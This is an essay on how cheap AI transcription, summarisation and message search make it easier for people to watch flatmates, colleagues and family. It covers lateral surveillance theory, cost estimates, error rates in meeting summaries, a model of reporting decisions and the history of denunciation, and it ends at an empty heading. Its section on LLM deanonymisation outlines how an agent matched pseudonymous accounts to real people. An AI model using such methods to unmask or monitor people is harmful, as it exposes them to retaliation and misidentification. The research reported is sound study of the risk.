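# AI tools that make peer monitoring cheap, and their effects on trust and speech

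## What peer monitoring is and how it has been studied

Peer monitoring means watching or recording people one lives with, works with or otherwise knows. Examples include a parent checking a child's phone, a colleague recording a meeting and a neighbour passing on doorbell footage. The term excludes states watching their citizens and employers watching their staff. People have always eavesdropped and gossiped, but AI software can now transcribe, summarise and search what people say and write, and recognise their faces, at a price ordinary people can afford. Researchers mainly study how peer monitoring affects trust and people's willingness to speak.

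Four people share a flat and a group chat. One of them suspects that the others complain about her, so she asks an AI assistant to list every complaint in the past year of messages. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a ChatGPT plug-in that makes this easy on a Mac. The plug-in lets the assistant read, summarise, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app, as Freedom of the Press Foundation explained in *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* (2026). The flatmate who installs it must grant it access. The other three are not asked and get no notice that the plug-in is there, as Esti Peshin pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too* (2026).

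### Capture, interpretation, report, consequence

Four separate things can happen in that flat, and it helps to keep them apart.

The first step in monitoring is capture. In this case, the chat program had stored the messages by default, long before anyone thought of monitoring. In other cases, someone deliberately switches on an AI notetaker (software that records, transcribes and summarises a meeting or conversation), which may also record bystanders who never chose to use it. Scholars call the continuous, automatic collection and analysis of people's digital traces "dataveillance". By OpenAI's account, as reported in The Jerusalem Post, the Messages plug-in reads messages only when a request calls for it and builds no standing index of them, so it would not count as dataveillance.

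AI has changed interpretation more than any other step. The assistant has to decide which messages are complaints about this flatmate. "Someone left the pan to soak again" could be one, or a joke, or a remark about somebody else. Suppose the year's chat holds 4,000 messages, eight of which complain about her, and the assistant flags ten messages, six of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are real complaints, is 60%. Its recall, the share of real complaints that it flags, is 75%. The assistant has misread only four of the 3,992 harmless messages, about one in a thousand, but those four make up 40% of its list because the base rate, the share of all messages that are real complaints, is only 0.2%.

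Here, a report means passing information about a person to someone who can impose a consequence, such as a parent, a manager, a platform, the police or an online crowd. In the flat, it could be the landlord, if she sends him the list as proof that one flatmate is harassing her. He might then decline to renew that flatmate's lease. The chain can stop at any point, and she may well read the list and say nothing. But mistakes carry over from one step to the next, and the landlord would see only the ten messages on the list, not the other 3,990.

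Pentzold (2017), in *Editorial Surveillance and the Management of Visibility in Peer Production*, cites an older and more technical list by Steve Mann, an artist who has written widely on surveillance. Mann says that people who engage in surveillance must control the capture, processing, storage, recall and transmission of sensory information. The list omits what the recipient does with the information, which is mostly what the person watched cares about, but it rightly includes storage and recall. Peshin also stresses their importance in discussing the plug-in, noting that an assistant with years of history can search a relationship's whole written record whenever its user asks, while a screenshot shows only one message that somebody picked out.

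### Lateral surveillance

Scholars call peer monitoring "lateral surveillance", a term the media scholar Mark Andrejevic introduced in 2005 in *The Work of Watching One Another*. The site Hacking With Care reposted the central passages in 2015 as *On Lateral Surveillance (when hell is other people)*. Andrejevic defines the term as "the use of surveillance tools by individuals, rather than by agents of institutions", to keep track of one another. It covers three main categories of people: romantic interests, family, and friends or acquaintances. It ranges from casually Googling someone new to buying keystroke-logging software, cameras or even a portable lie detector. Some of the tools have become too ordinary to notice, such as caller ID, which people with security worries once paid for and which is now on every mobile phone.

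Andrejevic attributes people's use of such tools to a general sense of risk and to what Andrejevic calls savvy skepticism, the habit of assuming that any public face hides something. Together they make it seem prudent to investigate a date or a babysitter with methods borrowed from marketing and law enforcement. This rests on an ideology that Andrejevic calls "responsibilization", which holds that individuals must learn to manage danger for themselves. Marginal Utility (2011), a blog that quotes the article's conclusion at length, describes the idea as managing risk by one's own wiles, through the market and technology, without help from the state, employers or the community. Family life and personal relationships come to resemble a small business, with outcomes to maximise and risks to reduce.

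Andrejevic argues that peer monitoring copies and amplifies top-down monitoring by police or employers rather than replacing it, because people carry the aims and methods of government into private life. In the flat, for example, the landlord has no access to his tenants' chat and no good reason to ask for it, but he could act on what it contains once a tenant has searched it for him.

Andrejevic uses representative examples and does not try to catalogue or count the practices. The article therefore makes a good case that a certain way of thinking exists and that companies sell to people who think that way. It cannot show how many people do, or whether checking up on a boyfriend in 2005 had much to do with ideology. A 2011 post on the blog Marginal Utility described the article's examples as outdated because social media had replaced them, but said the argument applied just as well to social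 media.

### Neighbouring kinds of watching

Researchers usually start from the sociologist David Lyon's definition of surveillance, quoted by Pentzold, as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence, management or protection. States and employers fit this definition easily because they have procedures, staff and formal power over the people they watch. A colleague who records a meeting for private notes has none of these and is engaged in peer monitoring. If the company requires the recording, it is employer surveillance, even if the same colleague makes it. If a colleague records for private notes but later forwards the transcript to a manager, peer monitoring has led to a report.

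Citizens who film the police are practising what Mann calls sousveillance, or watching from below. *Watchers, Watched, and Watching in the Digital Age* (Zorina, Bélanger and colleagues, 2021) gives the video of George Floyd's death in 2020 as an example, but also applies the word to people who observe their peers. *Interveillance* (2015), by the media scholar André Jansson, limits it to deliberate political or artistic reactions to surveillance. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it excludes peer monitoring such as a flatmate searching a chat, which does not hold power to account.

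### Control or company?

Several scholars viewed much the same behaviour more favourably than Andrejevic did. Anders Albrechtslund proposed the term "participatory surveillance" in a 2008 article on social networking, which Carfi quotes and discusses in *We Watch The Watchmen* (2008). Albrechtslund argues that people on these sites show themselves willingly, and that being seen helps them build an identity and meet others. He calls this kind of surveillance "potentially empowering, subjectivity building and even playful". One reader commented on Carfi's post that Facebook's claims over what its users posted were hard to reconcile with the idea of empowerment.

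Alice Marwick's 2012 concept of "social surveillance" lies somewhere between the two. As Jansson summarises it, the term covers both examining what others post and "looking at one's own content through other people's eyes". The watching is reciprocal, since people who give away information expect some in return. Marwick still calls it surveillance because users internalise the gaze of others and manage their own behaviour accordingly. Pentzold, drawing on Marwick, notes that mutual watching preserves any differences of power already in the relationship.

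Jansson thinks all three of these authors use the word surveillance too broadly. Jansson's alternative is "interveillance", a term also developed with Miyase Christensen in *Complicit surveillance, interveillance, and the question of cosmopolitanism* (2015). For Jansson, surveillance aims at control, follows systematic procedures, runs through formal hierarchies and flows mostly one way. Interveillance grows out of people's work on their own identities, happens in everyday routines among people whose power over each other is informal, and flows in both directions. Jansson objects that the check-ups Andrejevic describes are often "far from systematic" and may owe more to affection or curiosity than to a wish to control. Still, Jansson argues that people seek recognition from one another on platforms that offer only a simulation of it, in likes and follower counts, while the companies collect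 the data.

These authors mostly agree on what people do, but disagree about whether mutual watching is mainly a form of control or of sociability and care. Part of the disagreement is over words, because Andrejevic focuses on the tools and the reasons for buying them, Marwick on the effects on the person watched, and Jansson on the watcher's motives. For example, a mother who follows her son's location out of love may still change where he goes.

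Jansson's objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because it relies on a curious person glancing at a profile and moving on. When the same person can ask an assistant one idle question and have it read a year of messages, the search is systematic even though the motive is only curiosity. The exchange is also less mutual, because the flatmates wrote their messages for each other but only one of them has had an assistant search the whole record.

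Jansson's *Perceptions of surveillance* (2012) analysed a 2009 Swedish postal survey sent to 3,000 people, of whom 1,657 replied. Respondents rated how far each of twelve things put personal integrity at risk. About 72% saw a very high or rather high risk in the spread of private images online, 49% in social media and 27% in cameras in public places. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, sorted the twelve items into state surveillance, commercial surveillance and interveillance. This suggests that Swedes saw watching by peers as distinct from watching by the state or companies. But three of the four interveillance items involve pictures or cameras, so the grouping may partly reflect unease about images. Jansson calls the interveillance label tentative.

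The best support for seeing peer monitoring as care comes from settings where everyone can see who is monitoring whom. Pentzold spent 2010 to 2013 among the volunteers who write Wikipedia. The site records nearly everything they do, and they use "watchlists" that show every change to pages they follow. One editor followed 3,500 pages and admitted that this was far too many. The lists help volunteers catch vandalism quickly, and they let a project admit almost anyone without checking credentials first. Unlike the flatmates, all the editors can see the same record.

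### Trust, assurance and the chilling effect

Peer monitoring is somewhat awkward even on Wikipedia. Pentzold quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who observed that people like to show that they trust each other, but also know that anyone who needs to show trust probably doesn't feel it.

Distinguishing trust from assurance makes the puzzle easier to handle. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone without checking on them, while assurance is confidence that someone will behave well because misconduct would be detected and punished. If the flatmates learn about the assistant and become scrupulously polite, the woman who installed it has gained assurance. That doesn't settle whether she has lost trust, or had already lost it when she typed the question.

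Jansson's survey asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how far one can trust people in general. Those who trusted more saw less risk in state and commercial surveillance, but on average they worried just as much as everyone else about interveillance, or mutual watching. Among people with less education, however, those who trusted more did worry less about it. Jansson's explanation is that mutual watching calls for a kind of trust tied to a particular setting. That seems right for the flat, where trusting people in general is no guide to what one flatmate will do with a chat log.

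A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or conduct because they fear the consequences of being observed. Self-censorship is a chilling effect on speech, in which people withhold or soften what they would otherwise have said, as when a flatmate stops mentioning the dirty pan. Experiments and surveys have tried to measure how often this happens, mostly when governments or companies are watching.

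### Why the subject is hard to study

In the flat, the woman who typed the question is the watcher, her flatmates are the people watched, OpenAI made the tool, and the landlord receives the report. Each knows only part of what happened. The landlord cannot tell what the assistant left out, and if a lease is not renewed, the flatmates may never learn why. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Freedom of the Press Foundation, OpenAI says that message content stays on the user's computer unless the user chooses to save it to the cloud. This gives the flatmates some protection, but it also leaves researchers with little data.

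Older theories don't help much when so many parties are involved. The best known is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every inmate and inmates couldn't tell when the guard was looking. Zorina and colleagues reviewed the research on digital monitoring and found that most of it either fixed in advance who watches whom, as the panopticon does, or ignored the people and traced the data. It also tended to treat the tool as finished. They point to the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic, which governments, technology companies and privacy advocates all helped to shape, and to Norway, where data protection regulators vetoed the health authority's app. An assistant that reads messages can change too. If OpenAI decided to notify everyone in a chat, the flatmates' position would change immediately, and findings about the old version might no longer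 hold.

Results from one setting are also a poor guide to another. *Spaces of everyday surveillance* compares sports trackers, parental monitoring and security cameras, and concludes that the effects of surveillance depend on the particular arrangement of people and devices in each case. Lyon (2017), in *Surveillance Culture*, argues that older ideas such as the "surveillance state" need supplementing with attention to the active part that watched people play. Christensen and Jansson complained in 2015 that most scholarship examined surveillance on a large scale and had explored everyday experience much less. Pentzold could study that experience on Wikipedia because the site records its editors' actions and the editors were willing to talk about them. Private questions to an AI assistant are harder to study because they leave no public record, and the people best placed to describe their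 effects may not know that anyone asked them.

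## How AI tools cut the cost of watching other people

Recording other people was easy well before AI could make sense of the recordings. Phones have had microphones and cameras for years, and chat programs keep messages by default. Reviewing the recordings took more effort, because somebody had to play the audio or read the log. An hour of audio takes about an hour to hear, and most of it has nothing to do with what the listener wants to know. So most recordings went unplayed, and people got used to a kind of privacy that depended on nobody having time to review them.

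It was always possible in principle to work out who was behind a pseudonymous online account, but it took so much skilled work that hardly anyone was worth the trouble. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this "practical obscurity" in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Chat logs and folders of old meeting recordings were obscure in much the same way. Large language models (LLMs), the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can now do the hours of reading involved.

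### The price of reading a year of messages

A group chat busier than the flatmates', with 200 messages a day averaging 15 words each, produces 3,000 words a day and about 1.1 million a year. Someone reading at 250 words a minute would need 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks, to read a year's messages once. Few people are suspicious enough to do that, and anyone who tried would soon start skimming.

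AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so the year's chat holds about 1.46 million tokens. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable general model, at $8 per million input tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, at $2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). GPT-6 Luna, a model for routine jobs such as summarising, is at the bottom of the range. OpenAI launched it in September at 10 cents per million tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

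| Reader | Price | One pass through the chat |
|---|---|---|
| A hired person | $15 an hour (assumed) | $1,095 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 per million tokens | $11.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 per million tokens | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.15 |

The figures for the models are slightly low because they leave out the names and times attached to each message, as well as the model's answer, for which OpenAI charges five times as much per token as for input. If Astra produced 50,000 tokens of working and answers, the bill would rise by $2. The software would also have to split the year's chat into at least two parts, because OpenAI's *Compare models* gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens at once for Astra and Sol. The split may separate a remark in October from the quarrel in March that is needed to understand it.

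Even so, the most expensive model in the table costs about a hundredth of what the hired reader would. AI has probably made monitoring easier by more than that price difference, because hardly anyone would have hired a reader and admitted their suspicion to another person. They can have an assistant go through the log without that admission.

Prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls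 about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

If the price of reading chats fell at the average rate, a pass as good as Astra's would cost about 90 cents in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, which would put the cost between $1.17 and $2.34. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and none of their five benchmarks measures whether a model can tell a complaint from a joke. The difference between these estimates hardly matters for checking one chat once, since $12 was already affordable, but it matters more to anyone who wants to watch several people all the time.

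The time needed for human review is falling more slowly. Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that their figure leaves out retries and the human who signs off on the result. In peer monitoring, that human is the watcher. If an assistant flags ten messages in the busy chat, the watcher can look up all ten in a few minutes and discard the ones it misread. Finding the complaints it missed would take the full 73 hours. It is fairly lucky for the people being watched that false flags are quicker to catch, since those are the errors that hurt them, but the watcher still has to check.

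### What the software does with a record

Many records start as audio, which transcription turns into text. OpenAI has listed prices of $0.0045 a minute (27 cents an hour) for transcribing recorded audio and $0.017 a minute (about a dollar an hour) for live transcription. Background noise and overlapping speech cause errors in the text. Even a transcript with every word right normally leaves out the speakers' tone.

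The software then has to work out who spoke. It divides the audio into stretches, gives each one a label such as "speaker 1", and may later attach names. These labels usually contain errors, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), which reviews two competitions for systems that transcribe conversations from microphones across the room. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common error in which one person's short remark runs into another's longer turn and the software credits both to one speaker. This can matter a great deal when the short remark is the important one. For example, if Ana mutters "he should be sacked" during Ben's long account of a delayed order, the transcript may attribute her words to Ben.

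An AI notetaker typically transcribes a conversation and condenses the transcript into a few paragraphs in one go, so its user may never see the transcript. According to *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, the model that writes the summary sometimes completes a half-finished sentence from context, and sometimes writes so generally that it blurs the differences between speakers. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies the errors in dialogue summaries, including swapped speakers, changed meanings, missed turns, and explanations that don't come from the conversation, such as a reason why somebody said something. For peer monitoring, an invented reason may be worse than a wrong word, because people judge a remark largely by its motive.

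*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* points out that a language model can also correct or make up for some errors in the transcript and speaker labels, and still produce a useful summary. That helps a colleague who missed the meeting and wants to know what the team decided. It's less reassuring for someone who wants to know who made a rude remark, because a reader can't tell from the summary whether the model corrected an error or guessed wrong.

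An assistant can also answer questions about a record of messages that the user supplies, as the flatmate's did. A request to list every complaint about her presupposes that there are some, so the assistant is probably more likely to include a borderline message than if she had asked how the others generally talk about her.

Alerts remove the need to ask. The user writes a condition once, such as "tell me if anyone mentions moving out", and the software checks each new message and sends a notification when one matches. Accurate alerts need context, which costs money. Checking each of the 200 daily messages on its own with GPT-6 Luna would cost about 15 cents a year. If the software also reread the previous 200 messages every time, so that it could tell a threat from the end of a running joke, the cost would rise about 200-fold, to $29 a year before any discount for repeated text. With Astra,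 it would be over $2,300. Whoever builds the alert can save money by having the software read messages once a day, which delays the notification, or by giving the model less context, which makes misreadings more likely.

### How often assistants get conversations wrong

The most detailed recent measurement is Microsoft's *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three assistants on transcripts of 20 meetings: six about product design, six about academic research and eight parliamentary sessions. An AI system wrote questions that a participant might ask, tracked which kinds produced bad answers, and asked more of those. A separate grading model, given only the transcript, the question and the answer, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and again for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure. GPT-5.2-chat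 failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%.

These rates overstate the errors an ordinary user would see, because the system was designed to search for hard questions. On five of the transcripts, 7.1% of questions from the full search led to failures, compared with 2.9% when the system picked the type of question at random. The grader also made mistakes. In a check on separate meetings, about 85% of the answers it failed were actually bad, and it caught about 81% of the bad answers. The three models are now several generations old, and current ones probably do better, since failures fell steeply from the weakest model to the strongest.

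These rates may understate how often AI would fail in peer monitoring, though. The assistants worked from finished transcripts, so misheard words and wrong speaker labels would add to the errors. They also did worse on informal talk, which is closer to how families and flatmates speak. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about the design meetings, where people changed the subject quickly, and on 3.4% of those about parliament, where they took turns.

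Khairy and colleagues sorted the errors into eight categories. The largest, at 27.3%, was overconfident paraphrase, which would include turning "maybe we could ask him to leave" into "they agreed that he should leave". Another 16.9% involved amounts or quantities that the transcript didn't support, and 16.0% attributed words to the wrong speaker. Weaker models more often got the speaker wrong, while the best model's characteristic error was inventing action items, the tasks that people take away from a meeting. An invented action item could make it look as if a colleague had failed to do something they never agreed to do.

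Some of these questions may be hard for any model. Khairy and colleagues gave the 1,047 questions that had caused failures to five models, including two from other developers, and all five failed on the same 124. They attribute most failures to the way people use language in conversation, and fewer to forgetting facts. Lost irony is a failure of the first kind, but it is harder to measure. The test would miss much of the irony that gets lost in practice, because it compares answers with a written transcript, which leaves out tone of voice.

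### What a summary leaves out

Suppose Priya says at a team lunch, "One more spreadsheet and I'm burning this place down." Everyone laughs, including her manager, and she sends him the spreadsheet that afternoon. An audio recording would preserve the laughter, but a transcript might contain only the words. A summary might read, "Priya expressed frustration with her workload and talked about burning down the office."

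That sentence leaves out the laughter, the manager's presence and the spreadsheet, which would have led a listener to excuse the remark. Someone who reads an odd line in a full chat log can at least scroll up for context, but the reader of the summary has no hint that any context is missing. A grader comparing the sentence with the transcript might still give it full marks.

The longer a conversation runs, the more a short summary has to leave out. At 150 words a minute, half an hour of talk is 4,500 words. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* describes tests that asked for summaries of about 200 words, which is less than 5% of that length. A summary is more likely to include a dramatic remark than the "anyway, it's fine" that took it back ten seconds later. Summaries also tend to put everything into the same slightly official prose, so friends who constantly trade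 insults and emoji can sound like people in a dispute.

People who pass on gossip also drop context, and their memories are less reliable than a transcript. But the listener usually knows who they are and what grudges they hold, and can ask them whether Priya was joking, because they were at the lunch. An assistant with only the transcript has to guess from the words, and its summary has no obvious author whose grudges a reader could allow for.

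Summaries can also protect people by leaving out detail. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* treats overly general summaries as a fault, but such a summary would report Priya's remark only as "the team discussed workload". That protection is lost once someone asks the assistant what Priya said about her job.

### Linking a record to a name

AI can also suggest who wrote a body of anonymous text, and the fall in cost is best measured for this use. In the main experiment by Lermen and colleagues, a language model summarised what a person had posted, then an AI agent searched the web for people who matched the summary and checked the candidates it found. The researchers withheld the exact prompts and tools to prevent misuse. The process cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

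To be able to check the agent's answers, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had the agent try to identify each user. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. At those prices, each correct identification cost between about $1.50 and $6.

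A second test involved people who had not advertised who they were. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from 125 interviews in which scientists told an AI how they use AI in their work, and then published them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had described past research. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They had to check the matches by hand and say that nobody can fully verify their accuracy.

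Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they probably reveal more about themselves than people who are. An agent would therefore likely find a smaller share of users elsewhere. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, since they see no reason an agent would guess wrongly more often about other people. Even if that's right, precision could still fall below 90%. If the agent tried to identify 338 users who were more careful, and again named 25 wrong people but only 34 right ones, its precision would be 58%.

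An investigator can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones. In a larger experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With a threshold strict enough for 99% precision, their method still found 45.1% of these people, while an older technique that didn't use language models found 0.1%. People who have written more are much easier to match. The researchers also split individual Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

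The researchers attribute the change mainly to lower cost. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but the agents did in minutes what could take an investigator hours. Someone who is only mildly curious can now do for a few dollars what a determined ex-partner could sometimes have done in a free weekend ten years ago.

Friends and colleagues also have an advantage over the strangers in these experiments, because they can often guess who the candidates are. Someone who wants to know which of 30 colleagues wrote an anonymous post about the office has far fewer candidates to search than 89,000 accounts, and Lermen and colleagues found that their method worked better with fewer candidates. In that experiment, however, the right person was always among the candidates. If a former employee or somebody's spouse wrote the post, choosing any of the 30 would be wrong,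 and the method is safe only if it declines to choose.

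## How cheap evidence changes the decision to report someone

An assistant can read a year of a busy group chat for a few dollars, but most people who could afford that will never ask it to. They would have to expect to find something, and to gain by telling somebody about it. A simple model combines these considerations. Let p be the chance of finding something reportable, V the net value to the watcher of reporting it, and w the cost of watching, which includes time and embarrassment as well as money. Someone who only wants to make a report will watch when

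p × V > w

Suppose Tom thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague has padded her expenses, and reporting it would be worth $200 to him. Searching for evidence is then worth $2 to him on average (0.01 × $200). If the search would take several evenings of reading, and he values that time at $500, he doesn't search. If an assistant reduces the cost to $1, he does. Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance that her business partner is stealing from her, and reporting it would be worth $5,000 to her. Searching is worth $1,500 to her on average, so she would do it whether it cost $500 or $1.

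The cheaper tool therefore changes what Tom does but not what Nadia does. The searches it adds are worth between $1 and $500 to the people making them, which usually means a weak suspicion, a small stake or both. If 1,000 people were in Tom's position and ten in Nadia's, only the ten would search at $500, and they would make three reports on average. At $1, all 1,010 would search and make 13 reports on average, and the ten extra reports would all be minor. About 990 of the new searches would go through the affairs of someone who has done nothing reportable. The model doesn't include the harm to those people.

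People don't multiply probabilities before they open a chat log. The value of p is the watcher's own guess, and a jealous or frightened person will guess high. Many searches also have nothing to do with reporting. The flatmate who asked for a list of complaints about her mainly wanted to know what the others thought. Once she has the list, the search is already done, so whether she sends it to the landlord depends only on V. The model probably misses many reports that start as curiosity. Other people would never inform on a friend, whatever they found. Their V is negative, so a lower w makes no difference to them.

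### What a report is worth to the person making it

V bundles together several gains and losses. The gains are any reward, the moral satisfaction of stopping something wrong, and revenge. The losses are the effort of making the report, the risk of retaliation and the damage to a relationship. Most of the gains arrive only if the recipient does something about the report, so if a is the chance that the recipient acts,

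V = a × (reward + satisfaction + revenge) − effort − retaliation − lost relationship

AI hardly touches the reward, the satisfaction or the revenge. It lowers the effort, and it can raise a.

Suppose a tenant would pay $600 to see the landlord deal with a noisy neighbour, and the landlord acts on one unsupported complaint in five. Writing the complaint takes $60 worth of time, and the tenant puts the risk of retaliation and a soured relationship at $90. V is then $120 − $150, or −$30, so the tenant keeps quiet. Now suppose an AI assistant turns a month of phone recordings into a dated log and drafts the letter. If the effort falls to $10, the risk stays the same, and the landlord acts on half of such complaints, V becomes $300 − $100, or $200, so the tenant complains. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI can lead to new reports without any new monitoring, because the tenant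 already knew about the noise.

A complaint drafted by an AI assistant is also calmer than what most angry people would write themselves. A manager who received three furious pages in capitals could guess that the writer held a grudge. If an assistant turns the same grudge into a numbered list of dated incidents, the manager loses that clue. Transcripts and summaries have a similar effect, because they look more reliable than memory even when the software has dropped a joke or credited a remark to the wrong person.

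AI does much less to reduce the risks of retaliation and lost friendships, and may increase both. A copied message can make the reporter easier to identify than an accusation from memory, which could come from almost anyone who has met the accused. If the message comes from a chat of four people, the accused will soon work out which of the other three reported it.

V also depends on what happens to people who stay silent. In *See Something, Say Something*, a Knowable Magazine interview, Patrick Bergemann, a sociologist who has spent 15 years studying why people tell on one another, describes reporting as a decision in two stages. People first have to recognise that something worth reporting has happened, then decide whether to report it. Other people influence both stages. If someone makes a sexist joke and nobody else in the room reacts, the person it offended is less likely to think of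 it as harassment.

An assistant can take over the first stage. It processes the transcript without taking into account that everyone else let the joke pass, and may label the joke possible harassment. The label could help someone who had talked herself into dismissing what she heard, or it could turn a joke that bothered nobody into an incident. Either way, whoever reads it must then decide whether to report the joke. In *A Little Swine*, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick proposes a parlour game in which players decide whose wrongdoing they would report, and to whom. Her examples include a son's marijuana-growing, a neighbour's tax evasion and a colleague's affair with a student. In ordinary life, most people avoid such decisions because they don't know about the wrongdoing, or can say they didn't.

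An alert takes away that excuse, particularly if it leaves a dated record. A team leader whose notetaker flagged a bullying remark in March will find it awkward to explain in June why she did nothing. If she expects that conversation, she has more reason to report the remark, even though she has no grudge and expects no reward. Some people will pass on flags they don't believe so that someone else has to decide.

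### Denunciation when watching was already cheap

Villagers and neighbours have always been able to overhear one another with little effort, so the history of denunciation gives some idea of what people do when w is close to zero. Garton Ash's *Comparative Horrors* quotes a working definition of denunciation that Fitzpatrick and another historian, Robert Gellately, gave in a 1997 collection of essays. They define it as a spontaneous message from a citizen to the state, or to another authority such as a church, that accuses somebody of wrongdoing and at least implicitly calls for punishment. An informer, by contrast, usually has a regular, paid arrangement with the police.

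Nazi Germany's secret police, the Gestapo, relied heavily on denunciations because it had few officers. In Prussia in 1935, it had one officer for every 25,000 people, according to Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action*. Regional studies that Mallmann cites found that private denunciations led to 55 to 80% of charges for certain offences, including "treacherous" remarks and listening to foreign radio. In Gellately's sample of Gestapo files on friendships between Germans and Polish workers in three regions, officers had discovered none of the friendships by direct observation, according to a University of Oregon page on the data.

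People did this without a legal duty to inform. In 1939 the regime dropped a plan for a "people's information service", which would have punished those who failed to report, because officials feared it would damage national solidarity. Mallmann concludes that most denouncers were pursuing personal quarrels or business rivalries, which they presented as political, rather than acting on Nazi convictions. In Frankfurt, a judge's wife resented two Jewish girls whom her husband had befriended, and she urged the Gestapo to deport them. The Gestapo, which hadn't known until then that the girls were Jewish, put them on the next transport.

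Fitzpatrick credits the sociologist Jan Gross with the theory that denunciation "privatised" the totalitarian state by letting individuals use its power to settle their own disputes. In the model's terms, the state offered citizens a very high a. The denouncer supplied a sentence or two, and the police did the rest of the work. This is also why the number of denunciations is a poor measure of support for a regime. Gellately argues in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* that the findings force historians to rethink what they mean by willingness and consent.

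Soviet citizens had a wider range of reasons. Fitzpatrick describes Communists who accused one another of disloyalty, some out of real suspicion and some to get rid of a person. Even more often, ordinary citizens denounced their bosses for taking bribes, embezzling or bullying. Fitzpatrick regards this as whistle-blowing, and as a weapon of the weak, since people had few other ways to seek redress. It was risky, because the higher authorities might send the complaint back to the boss it was about. Denunciations within families seem to have been fairly rare, largely because naming one member as an enemy of the people endangered all the others. Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion*, gives more weight to fear, which she considers the main motive, especially during the Great Terror of 1936 and 1937.

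Private grievance and fear of the authorities should produce different reports. To separate the two, *Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann 2017) compares people who stood to gain something from the authorities by denouncing someone with people who did not. Its first comparison uses 468 denunciations from a diocese in northern Spain between 1486 and 1502. Most of the accused, and probably most of the accusers, were conversos, people of Jewish descent whose families had become Christian. Until 1500, conversos who confessed and named others within a grace period, usually 30 days, could expect to escape the Inquisition's worst punishments. From 1500 the inquisitors still invited denunciations but no longer offered protection in return.

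The second comparison comes from Russia between 1613 and 1649, where anyone could report treason or insults against the tsar. Free people gained nothing by reporting, but prisoners and people whom officials were arresting or beating believed a denunciation might get them out of trouble. Bergemann compared 177 denunciations from this group with 234 from free people.

| Share of denunciations | Accuser hoped to gain from the authorities | Accuser had no such hope |
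|---|---|---|
| Spain: accused someone from the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Spain: accused someone they knew closely | 27% | 51% |
| Spain: accused someone already dead | 25% | 5% |
| Spain: accused more than one person | 23% | 13% |
| Russia: accused more than one person | 18% | 3% |
| Russia: officials judged the accusation false | 74% | 28% |

People who needed to please the authorities accused anyone who would satisfy them, including the dead, who could suffer little harm and could not retaliate. People without that pressure accused one living person close to them. Close relationships, which Bergemann defined to include housemates, co-workers and business partners, accounted for nearly twice the share of their accusations. Among Russian accusers who admitted lying, 18% of those who were free gave spite as a reason, compared with 2% of prisoners. In *Judge Thy Neighbor*, Bergemann (2019)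 extends the comparison to Nazi Germany and also finds that resentments and grudges often drive reports where authorities offer no incentives.

The comparisons are imperfect. Few of the Spanish records date from between 1492 and 1500, and Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, so accusations of Jewish practices may have fallen from 46% to 27% partly because neighbours had less to see. Russian prisoners may have been more willing to lie than free people. The files also include only people who denounced someone. They are good evidence about whom people choose to report, but they can't show how many others knew something and kept quiet, which an estimate of V would need.

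History supports the prediction that people report minor offences when monitoring is easy. Spanish inquisitors pursued curses that people had uttered in anger, and Russian officials pursued drunken remarks about the tsar. But AI may not lead to denunciation on that scale, because these authorities punished people on very little evidence. The Inquisition's court in Valencia convicted 99.4% of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530. A modern court or personnel department is much harder to use against someone on so little evidence, though a landlord or an online crowd may not be.

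### Official invitations and rewards

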